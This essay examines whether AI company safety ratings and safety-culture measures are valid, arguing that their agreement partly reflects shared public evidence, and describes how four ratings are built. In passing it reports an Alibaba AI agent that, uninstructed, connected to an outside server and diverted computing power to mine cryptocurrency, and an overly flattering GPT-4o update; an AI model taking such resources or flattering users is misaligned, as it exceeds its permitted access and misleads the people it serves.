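# Shared public evidence in AI company safety ratings and safety culture measures

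## What safety ratings and culture measures are, and why their agreement is taken as evidence

A safety rating is a published score or grade that an outside body gives an AI company for its safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for instance, a panel of seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade among nine companies, and gave Mistral an F. Such grades are useful to regulators and investors because few outsiders can watch how a company handles a worrying test result.

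Safety culture is how an organisation's people treat safety in practice, including whether someone with a concern can raise it and be heard. The idea has long been used in the nuclear industry, and *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, takes its definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a strong safety culture, by that definition, the habits and attitudes of people and institutions ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, ahead of other priorities. An organisation's culture can differ from its written policy. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but held that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company.

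A culture measure is any procedure that turns evidence about a company into a score for its safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses nuclear facilities on things like leadership's commitment, the system for reporting risks, employees' understanding of those risks and the resources that go to safety. Most of this is hard to see from outside, so outsiders scoring an AI company usually have to work from the public record, which is everything they can read about the company, including policies, reports, press coverage, court filings and statements by staff. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working for the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks. They counted culture as one part of risk governance and used only the text of each framework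 as evidence.

### Why a culture measure needs a criterion

It is easy to produce a number from policies and press reports. To find out whether the number reflects safety culture, one has to compare it with something else, which psychologists call a criterion. The textbook *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines a criterion as the standard used to evaluate a test. In the usual procedure, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and correlates the two. Employers and armed forces have long done this with selection tests. According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), their criteria include training grades, job knowledge tests and supervisors' ratings.

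The natural way to test a measure of AI companies' safety culture would be to check whether companies with worse scores later have more catastrophes. This is hard to do because there are only about a dozen companies to compare and, hopefully, no catastrophes to count. As long as every company has a count of zero, scores can't correlate with it. Even one catastrophe would be weak evidence, because among nine companies, a measure with no validity would have a one in nine chance of having ranked the affected company last. Stelling and colleagues note that older industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents, and they doubt that AI companies can do the same, since some of the possible harms are irreversible or global.

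Less serious incidents are more common, but they are hard to use as a criterion. The number that outsiders hear about depends partly on how openly a company reports them. Open reporting is a sign of good culture, so a company with a better culture may have more publicly known incidents. Major incidents also already count towards the Future of Life Institute's grades, so those grades could not provide separate support for a measure validated on incidents.

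The remaining option is expert ratings, which already exist, cover the right companies, and come from people who know the field. Personnel psychologists fell back on supervisors' ratings for much the same reasons, and later regretted how little they had examined them. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) recounts that by the middle of the twentieth century, hundreds of validity studies had made it clear that researchers had taken much more care over their tests than over the criteria they used to validate them.

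### Agreement, validity and contamination

Agreement is how closely two measures order or score the same companies. Researchers usually state it as a correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Five companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's assessment. The institute's order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. SaferAI's order is the same except that Meta, at 21%, ranks above Google DeepMind, at 20%. The rank correlation for those five is 0.9.

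Validity is how well a measure tracks what it claims to measure, here a company's actual safety culture. No one has true culture scores to check the measured ones against, so agreement between measures has to serve as evidence of validity instead. This is a reasonable inference. The philosopher A. J. Ayer wrote that a historian with many independent sources for a past event will be reasonably confident of their account if they agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959) quote him in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and base their own requirement on the word "independent".

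They hold that agreement between two measures of the same trait supports validity when the methods are as different as possible. If the methods are very similar, agreement shows only reliability, meaning that the procedure gives a consistent result.

Independence is a matter of degree on their account, so the pair of measures behind the 0.9 could lie anywhere between the two extremes. The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind also appears when Stelling and colleagues compare their scores with those of AI Lab Watch, another safety rating. They attribute it to differences in evidence, since they read only frameworks, while the other raters also consider things like research output and model cards (the documents that companies publish alongside a model). That seems right, and it suggests that shared evidence may explain some of the ratings' agreement on the other companies.

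This problem is called criterion contamination, which occurs when a criterion reflects something other than the quality it is meant to measure. The term is part of a scheme from Brogden and Taylor's *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950). The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology teaches a version of the scheme in *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), in which a criterion can omit something relevant (deficiency), include something irrelevant (contamination), use a scale with unequal units, or give its elements the wrong weights. The standard example of contamination is a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision making. The rating and the test score will agree, but that may be as much because the supervisor knew the score as because the employee makes good decisions.

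Expert ratings of AI companies can also be deficient, since outside experts may miss most of what happens when an employee objects to a launch. Contamination is harder to identify, because evidence shared by both measures can still be relevant. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a safety lead resigned after managers ignored her warnings. That is good evidence about culture and belongs in any measure of it. Contamination comes from anything else the report gets wrong and from differences in how closely the press follows each company. Both the relevant evidence and the contamination enter the two measures, and the correlation between the measures can't be used to separate them.

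### The circularity argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the worry runs as follows.

1. Outsiders who build a culture measure take their evidence from the public record.
2. The experts whose safety ratings serve as the criterion take much of their evidence from the same record.
3. The record has errors and gaps, and these tend to push both of a company's scores in the same direction.
4. The two sets of scores would therefore agree to some degree even if neither tracked the companies' actual safety culture.
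5. An observation supports a claim only so far as the observation would be less likely if the claim were false.
6. Conclusion: agreement with the ratings supports the validity of the culture measure less than equal agreement with an independent source would. If both rest wholly on the public record, their agreement shows only that two parties read the record alike.

A source is independent in this sense if its errors do not come from the public record, so it could contradict the record if the record were wrong.

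The third premise is easiest to see with a company that publishes little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives a company 1 on an indicator if a search finds public documents sufficient to show that it kept the commitment, and 0 if the documents fall short or don't exist. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices and sparse documentation. A company with careful staff and few published documents would score badly on both assessments, and again on any culture measure built from published policies. The scores would agree with each other but would all be wrong about the company's culture.

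The opposite error is also possible, because a company can write detailed commitments and not keep them. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders noticed in that case, but if nobody outside a company notices that it has broken a commitment, the commitment still raises every score based on it.

The second premise is the most open to dispute because it is a claim about what raters do, and its truth varies from one rating to another. The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. This added material that the public record lacked, but the companies wrote the answers themselves, and the answers become part of that record once the institute publishes them. Reviewers may also have private information from colleagues or former students inside the companies, which would weaken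 the premise, perhaps considerably. It is hard to say by how much because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

A defender of the ratings could also accept that the two measures share inputs but argue that the public record is broadly accurate, so measures that follow it are roughly right. This may well be true, but it would need support from evidence other than the agreement, because the measures would agree about as much if the record were misleading.

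### Three routes from one record to two scores

Two measures become dependent most simply when both use the same item of evidence, or different reports of the same event. If one measure cites a newspaper article on a resignation and another cites a podcast about it, they share an input even though their source lists don't overlap. SaferAI's assessment and the Future of Life Institute's index give a milder example. SaferAI scores safety frameworks on risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, and the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names. For a company in both assessments, SaferAI's score and that part of the institute's grade cover much the same documents under the same headings.

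Borrowing occurs when the people who produce one measure use the other measure's scores, or have at least seen them, as the supervisor had seen the test result. *Psychological Testing and Assessment* reserves the term criterion contamination for roughly this case, in which the criterion rests partly on the measure it should check. Borrowing can also be unintentional, as when someone builds a culture measure from press coverage that reports the rating. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's latest ranking within days of its release, and the institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured the previous edition. Dates can rule out borrowing in one direction, because a measure cannot draw on scores that did not yet exist when it was produced.

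Reputation is the hardest of the three to detect because it can influence raters even when they share no documents and don't consult each other's scores. Psychologists call the general phenomenon the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone influences their judgements of particular qualities. Edward Thorndike suspected it in 1920 when he found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality had a correlation of 0.63, far higher than any plausible correlation between the qualities themselves.

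In a starker case from 1934, Kelley and Krey measured eight traits in schoolchildren, once by classmates' ratings and once by a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske reprint the figures for the four most valid traits: courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Classmates' ratings of these four traits correlated with one another at between 0.63 and 0.78, while the correlations between the two methods' measures of the same trait were only 0.10 to 0.16. The word test was rather unreliable, which would lower the correlations between methods. Even so, children whom classmates rated high on one trait tended to be rated high on all four, and these ratings agreed only weakly with the word test.

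An AI company with a reputation for caution could benefit in the same way. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable evaluators may disagree over whether an ambiguous passage in a framework meets a criterion, and a reviewer's general opinion of the company can most easily influence the rating when the passage is ambiguous. The traditional remedy is to average over several reviewers. The army psychologist Harold Rugg recommended this in 1922, in work that Saal (1980) reviews, after blaming the inadequacy of single ratings on "general attitudes toward our associates and subordinates". Averaging cancels attitudes that differ from one rater to the next, but it doesn't remove impressions that all the raters share, and specialists who follow the same companies through the same news are likely to share many.

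One event can influence scores by all three routes. A prominent resignation might count directly in a culture measure, lower a safety rating that the measure's makers later read about, and worsen the company's reputation with everyone who scores it afterwards. Three apparent confirmations would then all come from one departure, whose reasons outsiders may have misunderstood.

Scores that share inputs can still be accurate. A company with an F may deserve it, and a culture measure built entirely from newspapers may be right. But agreement between such scores is not a reason to believe them. There can be other reasons, such as evidence that readers can check themselves. SaferAI publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a reader can check whether a company's framework contains the commitment in question. The framework can't show whether anyone at the company acts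 on that commitment, which is a matter of culture. Disagreement is still informative when inputs overlap. If two measures of safety culture use the same record but rank the companies differently, at least one of them has a problem, and readers can see this without an independent source.

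## What the published safety ratings are built from

The organisations behind the main safety ratings publish their methods, so readers can estimate how much each rating relies on the public record. The best known ratings are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, AI Lab Watch, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce. All four rely mainly on what companies have written about themselves. They differ in what other evidence the raters add and in how much the raters draw on each other's work.

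### How the AI Safety Index gets its evidence

The Summer 2026 edition of the index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

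Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, including system cards (technical reports on a model's capabilities and limits), research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with their leaders. The staff used these rather than secondary reports wherever they could. They also used news coverage, benchmark scores and assessments by other research organisations. They credit investigative journalists with uncovering practices that companies had not disclosed.

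Press coverage matters most for two indicators new to this edition, major safety incidents and military use of AI. For example, the evidence on Anthropic includes *Washington Post* reporting that Claude, Anthropic's model, may have been involved in targeting a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this, and a US military investigation was still under way. The Future of Life Institute lists the reported link among the reviewers' criticisms of Anthropic's military work. If the reporting is wrong, it may already have affected Anthropic's grade.

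Press reports and company documents also overlap. Alibaba researchers disclosed in a paper that during training, without instruction, one of their AI agents opened a connection to an outside server and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The index's entry on this incident cites both the paper and a *Forbes* article. These count as two sources of different types, but both presumably come from what the researchers chose to disclose.

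### The company survey

On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent the companies a 35-question survey. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies, and the rest cover external testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't, and it was the first time since the first edition that xAI hadn't answered.

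The survey is the part of the index most likely to go beyond the public record. Two questions, for example, cover financial and governance ties between a company and its external evaluators, which companies often leave out of their publications. But the institute has no way to check the answers, and some of them repeat what is already public. In its answer on incident response, OpenAI says it can withdraw a model update worldwide and gives the example of an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, whose withdrawal it had already written about in 2025.

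Companies also have an incentive to answer the survey, because doing so is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain. A company that does not answer loses credit on that indicator and wherever its answers would have filled a gap in the evidence.

The evidence given to reviewers includes a detailed survey answer from Alibaba Cloud on incident response, although the company is among those that sent no response. The answer may come from an earlier edition. If so, its statement that the company tested a full model rollback "within the last 12 months" was out of date when the reviewers read it.

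### Seven reviewers and one set of grading sheets

The Future of Life Institute arranged all this evidence in grading sheets, with the nine companies side by side, and sent the sheets to seven reviewers on 3 June. Reviewers graded the domains that suited their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

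This procedure uses the reviewers' knowledge well, since an expert may know that one indicator matters far more than the others. It also allows a halo effect, because a reviewer who thinks well of a company could unintentionally give more weight to the indicators on which it does well. Most of the reviewers also know the companies' earlier grades, because they served on the panel for the previous edition.

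Averaging the grades does little to correct mistakes in the grading sheets, because all seven reviewers read the same sheets. A reviewer who recognizes an error can disregard it, but the others will probably repeat it. Agreement among the reviewers would therefore be evidence that they interpret the sheets similarly, but only weak evidence that the sheets are correct.

### What the index takes from other organisations

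SaferAI developed the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain, which is why they share their names with SaferAI's own categories. SaferAI also gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence it had collected, and the institute's staff used that evidence in preparing their own. The risk governance indicator covers whether a company has a safety-oriented culture, so the index now also includes SaferAI's approach to judging culture from policy documents.

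The institute left all grading to its own reviewers instead of adopting SaferAI's scores. This is better because a reviewer can decide that a passage SaferAI thought weak is adequate. However, if SaferAI's researchers missed a relevant passage, the institute's staff may have missed it too.

The staff updated the material. The grading sheets use version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, from April 2026, whereas Stelling and colleagues had assessed version 2.2, from May 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta also published new versions in April 2026. OpenAI had not changed its framework since April 2025, nor xAI since August 2025, so both organisations presumably assessed the same text for those two companies.

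Two other domains contain material from outside organisations. For existential safety, the Future of Life Institute started from AI Lab Watch's list of companies' published technical safety research, then added more recent papers and companies that the list didn't cover. For governance, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people at AI companies who want to report risks, helped analyse whistleblowing policies.

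If reviewers gave equal weight to every indicator within a domain, a quarter of the overall grade would come from indicators that SaferAI, AI Lab Watch or the AI Whistleblower Initiative had helped with. The safety frameworks domain would make up a sixth of the grade, and the indicators on safety research and whistleblowing policy would each make up a twenty-fourth. The true share is unknown because reviewers choose their own weights.

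The index therefore borrows substantially and directly from other ratings, but most of it doesn't come from them. More of the overlap comes from all the raters reading the same company documents.

### SaferAI's assessment of frameworks

SaferAI's assessment has the narrowest inputs of the four. Stelling and colleagues read the twelve frameworks, which total over 100 pages, and scored them on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, and a second did it for the fourth, risk governance. Two others then reviewed everything.

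Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately set a demanding standard, and they note that low scores may be natural in a field that has had little time to develop its practices.

SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, used all public documents, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Some companies publish far more than others, so using all public documents could favour large companies. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

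These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments. The narrower scope also excludes press coverage, so a company's reputation can affect the scores only through the researchers' own impressions, and a sceptical reader can look for signs of this in their published reasoning. But the assessment then depends entirely on how companies describe themselves.

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, shows how a description can improve without any change in practice. It came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. This could have helped G42 even without favouritism in the scoring, because people who know what SaferAI thinks a good framework should contain will tend to write one that scores well by its standards. The result is not evidence that G42's staff take safety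 more seriously than Google DeepMind's.

SaferAI has since revised its ratings. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026, after its own reviewers had received their evidence. The update therefore can't have influenced the Summer 2026 grades, although most of the reviewers could have seen SaferAI's earlier scores.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is a website by Zach Stein-Perlman. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the post that launched it, he described it as a collection of information on what AI companies should do for safety and what they are doing. He later rebuilt its scorecard from scratch. The scorecard uses public information to give companies percentage scores in areas such as preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse of their models.

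In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. One commenter said it was silly to give a score based on guesswork, and someone replied that the numbers were much better than nothing. Both points seem fair, but a researcher using the numbers as a criterion should give more weight to Stein-Perlman's own doubts.

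In a notice on a copy of the site's front page, Stein-Perlman says he stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return or hand it over to someone else. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to 15 September 2025.

The scores therefore can't reflect anything companies did in 2026, such as Anthropic's replacement of its framework in February. They would be a poor criterion for a measure of current culture, because disagreement could mean only that a company had changed since it was scored. One advantage of their age is that later ratings and news can't have influenced them. A culture measure built only from events after September 2025 would share no events with AI Lab Watch, although a company's reputation could still influence both.

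### The Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about these models, including their training data, computing power, risks and effects on users. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

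The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes to the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter requirements for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time. But companies scored in both years also tended to do worse, and Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

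For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford CRFM asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta did so. The researchers prepared the reports for the other six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. They used AI agents to search for information and checked by hand everything the agents found.

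Companies that wrote their own reports scored much higher. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend heavily on how much effort companies put in. Another possible reason is that companies that already disclose a lot are more willing to write a report. Writing one is not enough for a high score. Anthropic didn't submit a report, yet it disclosed enough to satisfy almost every indicator that OpenAI satisfied, plus some others.

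Companies also used their 2024 reports to disclose new information publicly, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Anyone who later assesses those companies can read the reports and use the information that one group of raters obtained by asking, as with the Future of Life Institute's survey.

The Future of Life Institute lists the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Transparency Index as related work, not as research it incorporated. Any overlap between its own index and the Transparency Index probably comes from company documents that both use.

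### The sources side by side

The table lists the sources that each group of raters describes. "None stated" means that the raters don't mention such a source when they describe their method, though they may have used one.

| Rating | Company documents | Press | Company survey or submission | Benchmark tests | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index, 2026 | Main source | Yes, especially for incidents and military use | Survey, answered by 5 of 9 companies | 4 of 37 indicators | Indicators and evidence from SaferAI, research list from AI Lab Watch, but no scores |
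| Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025 | Safety frameworks only | No | No | No | No |
| Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch, to September 2025 | Yes, including research and model cards | Unclear, but uses "public information" | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Wan and colleagues, Transparency Index, 2025 | Main source | None stated | Reports from 7 of 13 companies | None stated | None stated |

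Company documents are the only source that all four ratings share. Surveys and submissions add information, but it also comes from the companies, which have the same reasons to present themselves well. Only press reports and benchmark results can regularly contradict a company's account of itself, and press reports also shape the company's reputation.

### Benchmark tests

Benchmarks are the clearest input that doesn't rest on reputation. Researchers give each company's model the same prompts and score the answers by the same rules. The AI Safety Index includes four sets of benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, on topics such as social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Stanford also runs AIR-Bench, which uses 5,694 tests to measure how often a model refuses inappropriate requests. The other two are TrustLLM,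 developed by 45 research institutions, and a collection from the Center for AI Safety that includes tests of honesty under pressure.

Two of the rated companies, OpenAI and Meta, made the AI models that act as judges on four of HELM Safety's five tests. The figures can also contain mistakes. The Future of Life Institute gives Google DeepMind's average on HELM Safety as 0.87, but this leaves out the fifth test, which measures social bias. The model's accuracy on that test is 0.00, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. A score of exactly zero looks more like a technical fault than extreme bias, so there may be a good reason to leave it out. Google DeepMind's average on AIR-Bench is given as 0.77, but the four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85, so either the average or the category scores must be wrong.

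Errors like these are a nuisance, but they don't come from the public record. A bad press report about Google would not cause them, and a culture measure built from press reports would not repeat them. In this respect, benchmarks suit a researcher looking for an independent source.

Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves and reveal very little about the people who made it. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest average on HELM Safety, 0.98, and Z.ai's had the highest on AIR-Bench, 0.94, but the reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud a D− and Z.ai an F on governance and accountability. A small team can train a model to refuse dangerous requests even if managers elsewhere in the company punish people who raise concerns. Benchmark scores also don't show whether anyone objected to releasing the model, or what happened to them if they did.

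For the eight companies with benchmark results (Meta had none), the rank correlation between benchmark score and governance grade is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the benchmark. This is weak evidence that benchmark scores are related to safety culture, because there are only eight companies, four of them have a grade of F, and the governance grades rely on public documents. The correlation may instead arise because companies with more money can afford both more safety training for their models and more staff to write policies.

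Benchmarks also have only a small influence on the index. They make up four of the nine indicators in one of the six domains, so with equal weights they would account for about 7% of the overall grade. Reviewers can also let other evidence outweigh them. xAI's model scored 0.87 on HELM Safety, well above Mistral's 0.67, but both companies got an F for current harms. In xAI's case, the reviewers reasonably gave more weight to reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including minors.

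### What the raters say their methods can't show

The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation of its index. It acknowledges that outsiders find it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute chose indicators for which public information exists, so the index leaves out important things that companies keep private, such as how much they spend protecting their models from theft.

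The institute adds that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. This is a reason for caution about using the index to validate a culture measure. A measure that detected something about culture that isn't in the documents might agree with the index less than a measure that only scored the documents again. A researcher who selected measures by their agreement with the index could then choose the worse one.

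In its index, the Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for safety practice, because leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' conduct. The reviewers could reach this conclusion only where some of that conduct was public, and they have little besides the company's own account of conduct that stays private.

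Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments, partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law and standards to help interpret the evidence. This should make the grades fairer, but the reviewers still have fewer company policies to read for these companies. Any culture measure that gives points for published policies would also disadvantage them, so its agreement with the index would partly reflect where companies are based.

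### The case for using public documents

A defender of the ratings can reply that public documents are the right evidence for some purposes. The Transparency Index is meant to measure disclosure, so a company that has excellent practices but tells nobody about them deserves a low score. An independent source inside the company might reveal those practices, but the score would still be correct.

Stelling and colleagues make a similar argument for frameworks. They chose criteria they believe companies should document publicly, because one purpose of a framework is to let outsiders hold the company to it. On this view, a missing commitment is a fault whatever the company does in private. Readers would also find it much harder to check scores that relied on confidential interviews.

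This defence works for claims about disclosure and commitments. It also shows that the circularity problem need not be the raters' fault. SaferAI can measure frameworks accurately, and the Transparency Index can measure disclosure accurately, but neither is a suitable criterion for culture. A company's score on either is not evidence of how its staff treat safety.

The AI Safety Index is harder to classify because it measures both disclosure and safety practices. Its information sharing domain measures disclosure directly, so a company that publishes nothing should do badly there. The other five domains use published documents largely as evidence of something else, such as how thoroughly a company tests its models. The overall grade is the average of all six domains, so a company can raise it by improving its practices or by describing them better, and readers can't tell from the grade alone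 which the company did.

New laws may bring companies' commitments and practices closer together. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. If regulators enforce it, a published commitment should become better evidence of what a company does. Companies might also respond by committing to less, which would lower their scores even if their practices stayed the same.

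## What outsiders' measures of safety culture are built from

Outsiders would need to know what happens when an employee objects to a launch even if the law made companies keep their published commitments. They usually get only partial evidence, when someone resigns, sues, leaks a document or answers a survey. The Future of Life Institute collects this evidence to assess whether staff can speak up, while Stelling and colleagues score safety culture using the promises in safety frameworks. The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions about the same company.

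### What outsiders can observe

The best-known signal is an employee leaving a company and giving a reason. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is first-hand testimony, but most people who leave give no public reason, and outsiders rarely hear from those who stay. The company and the former employee can also disagree about the reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, says OpenAI fired him for sending board members a memo about security gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI says he leaked confidential information.

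Whistleblowing cases become public when an employee goes to a regulator, a court or the press. This often happens after internal channels have failed, so outsiders hear little about concerns that a company handles well. The Future of Life Institute notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which gives staff at Chinese companies less reason to come forward. Many cases are unrelated to AI. One of the institute's entries for Google DeepMind concerns a Google sales employee who said the company retaliated after she reported a manager's behaviour towards clients. A tribunal judge dismissed her claims.

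Non-disparagement agreements are themselves evidence of a company's safety culture, but outsiders often learn of them late because the people who signed them can't easily talk. They also weaken the other signals when they stop departing staff from explaining why they left, so the company with the strictest agreements could have the cleanest record. Meta's agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach.

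Leaders' statements are easy to collect and easy to make. The Future of Life Institute describes the case of an Alibaba employee who publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in August 2021, after the company had ignored her internal complaints. The chief executive called the incident "shameful" and promised zero tolerance of harassment. Three months later, Alibaba dismissed the employee, saying she had spread false information.

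Leaks are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, reasoning that staff don't need to leak if the company deals with problems internally. But staff may also keep quiet out of fear. In January 2025 Meta's head of security warned employees that the company would punish leakers and dismiss them if necessary, and Meta fired about 20 people for leaking. Someone promptly leaked the warning, but if the threats had kept staff quiet, Meta would have looked better on this measure.

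Employee review sites such as Glassdoor publish anonymous comments from present and former staff. These comments could reveal problems that nobody takes to a journalist, but reviewers choose whether to post and mostly write about pay and management. A few unhappy safety researchers would hardly change a large company's average rating. The institute's entries on reporting culture don't cite these sites.

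Published policies are the easiest signal to compare across companies. An outsider can learn from them what employees are entitled to do, but not whether any have dared to do it.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring culture from conduct, in an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record". The institute uses it to judge whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation and with confidence that someone will act on them. It lists six kinds of evidence:

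- documented whistleblowing cases
- the use, scope and enforcement of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent
- evidence from third parties about psychological safety, meaning whether people feel able to speak up
- patterns of safety information leaking out
- departures linked to safety governance

The institute also describes a good company as one with a clear recent pattern of acting on employees' reports, leaders who praise internal critics, and no credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months. In at least one anonymous survey, 70% or more of its staff would have agreed with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Evidence from the past 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies get credit for reforms.

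This is a sensible standard, and the survey would add the most to press reports, although staff surveys have problems of their own. But none of the nine company entries in the Summer 2026 edition or the seven in the Summer 2025 edition reports such a survey. All eleven citations in the 2026 entries lead to news outlets or trade magazines. The institute lists six kinds of evidence but in practice depends mostly on what journalists have found out.

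Journalists find more at some companies than at others. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta cover all of Google and all of Meta, and companies with more employees will have more disputes even if their culture is no worse. Only one of the three disputes in Google DeepMind's 2026 entry involves AI. In that dispute, an engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google denies his claim.

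This indicator is one of four in the governance and accountability domain, alongside company structure and two on whistleblowing policies. Reviewers grade only whole domains, so the domain grade is the closest thing to a culture score that the institute publishes.

### How raters score silence

The Future of Life Institute uses the same one-sentence entry for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral to report that its staff found no public or media record of whistleblowing or retaliation incidents, disputes over non-disclosure agreements, or leaks. Employees at these companies may have little to complain about, they may be afraid to complain, or journalists may cover the companies less. The institute leaves its reviewers to decide how much the lack of a record should count.

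In the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote "None" for DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The table compares the entries and governance grades for the seven companies in both editions.

| Company | Reporting culture entry, Summer 2025 | Governance grade, Summer 2025 | Reporting culture entry, Summer 2026 | Governance grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One company statement | A− | Recap only | B |
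| OpenAI | Nine items | C− | One new dismissal and a recap | C |
| Google DeepMind | Five items | D | Three disputes and a recap | C− |
| Meta | Seven items | D− | News on one earlier case and a recap | D+ |
| xAI | None | C− | One leak, from a recap | F |
| DeepSeek | None | D+ | No record found | F |
| Z.ai | None | D+ | No record found | F |

In 2025, the three companies without a record got better governance grades than Google DeepMind and Meta. A year later all three got an F, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's grades had improved. The entries can't explain all of this because reviewers also considered the rest of the domain, which in 2025 included lobbying. The institute had also reworded its grading scale. By 2026 the definition of an F had changed from "no meaningful accountability" to having no credible accountability framework, which is harder on companies that publish little. Still,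 because the same panel process can produce both results, it would be unwise to treat the absence of bad news as evidence for or against a company.

xAI's C− also shows how late evidence can arrive. The company gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form with a duty to serve the public, in May 2024. The news became public only in August 2025, a month after the C−.

Future of Life Institute staff score each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether it protects the identity of a person who reports a concern. Their explicit rule is to give 0 on any item where they have no information. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each average 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai each average 0.

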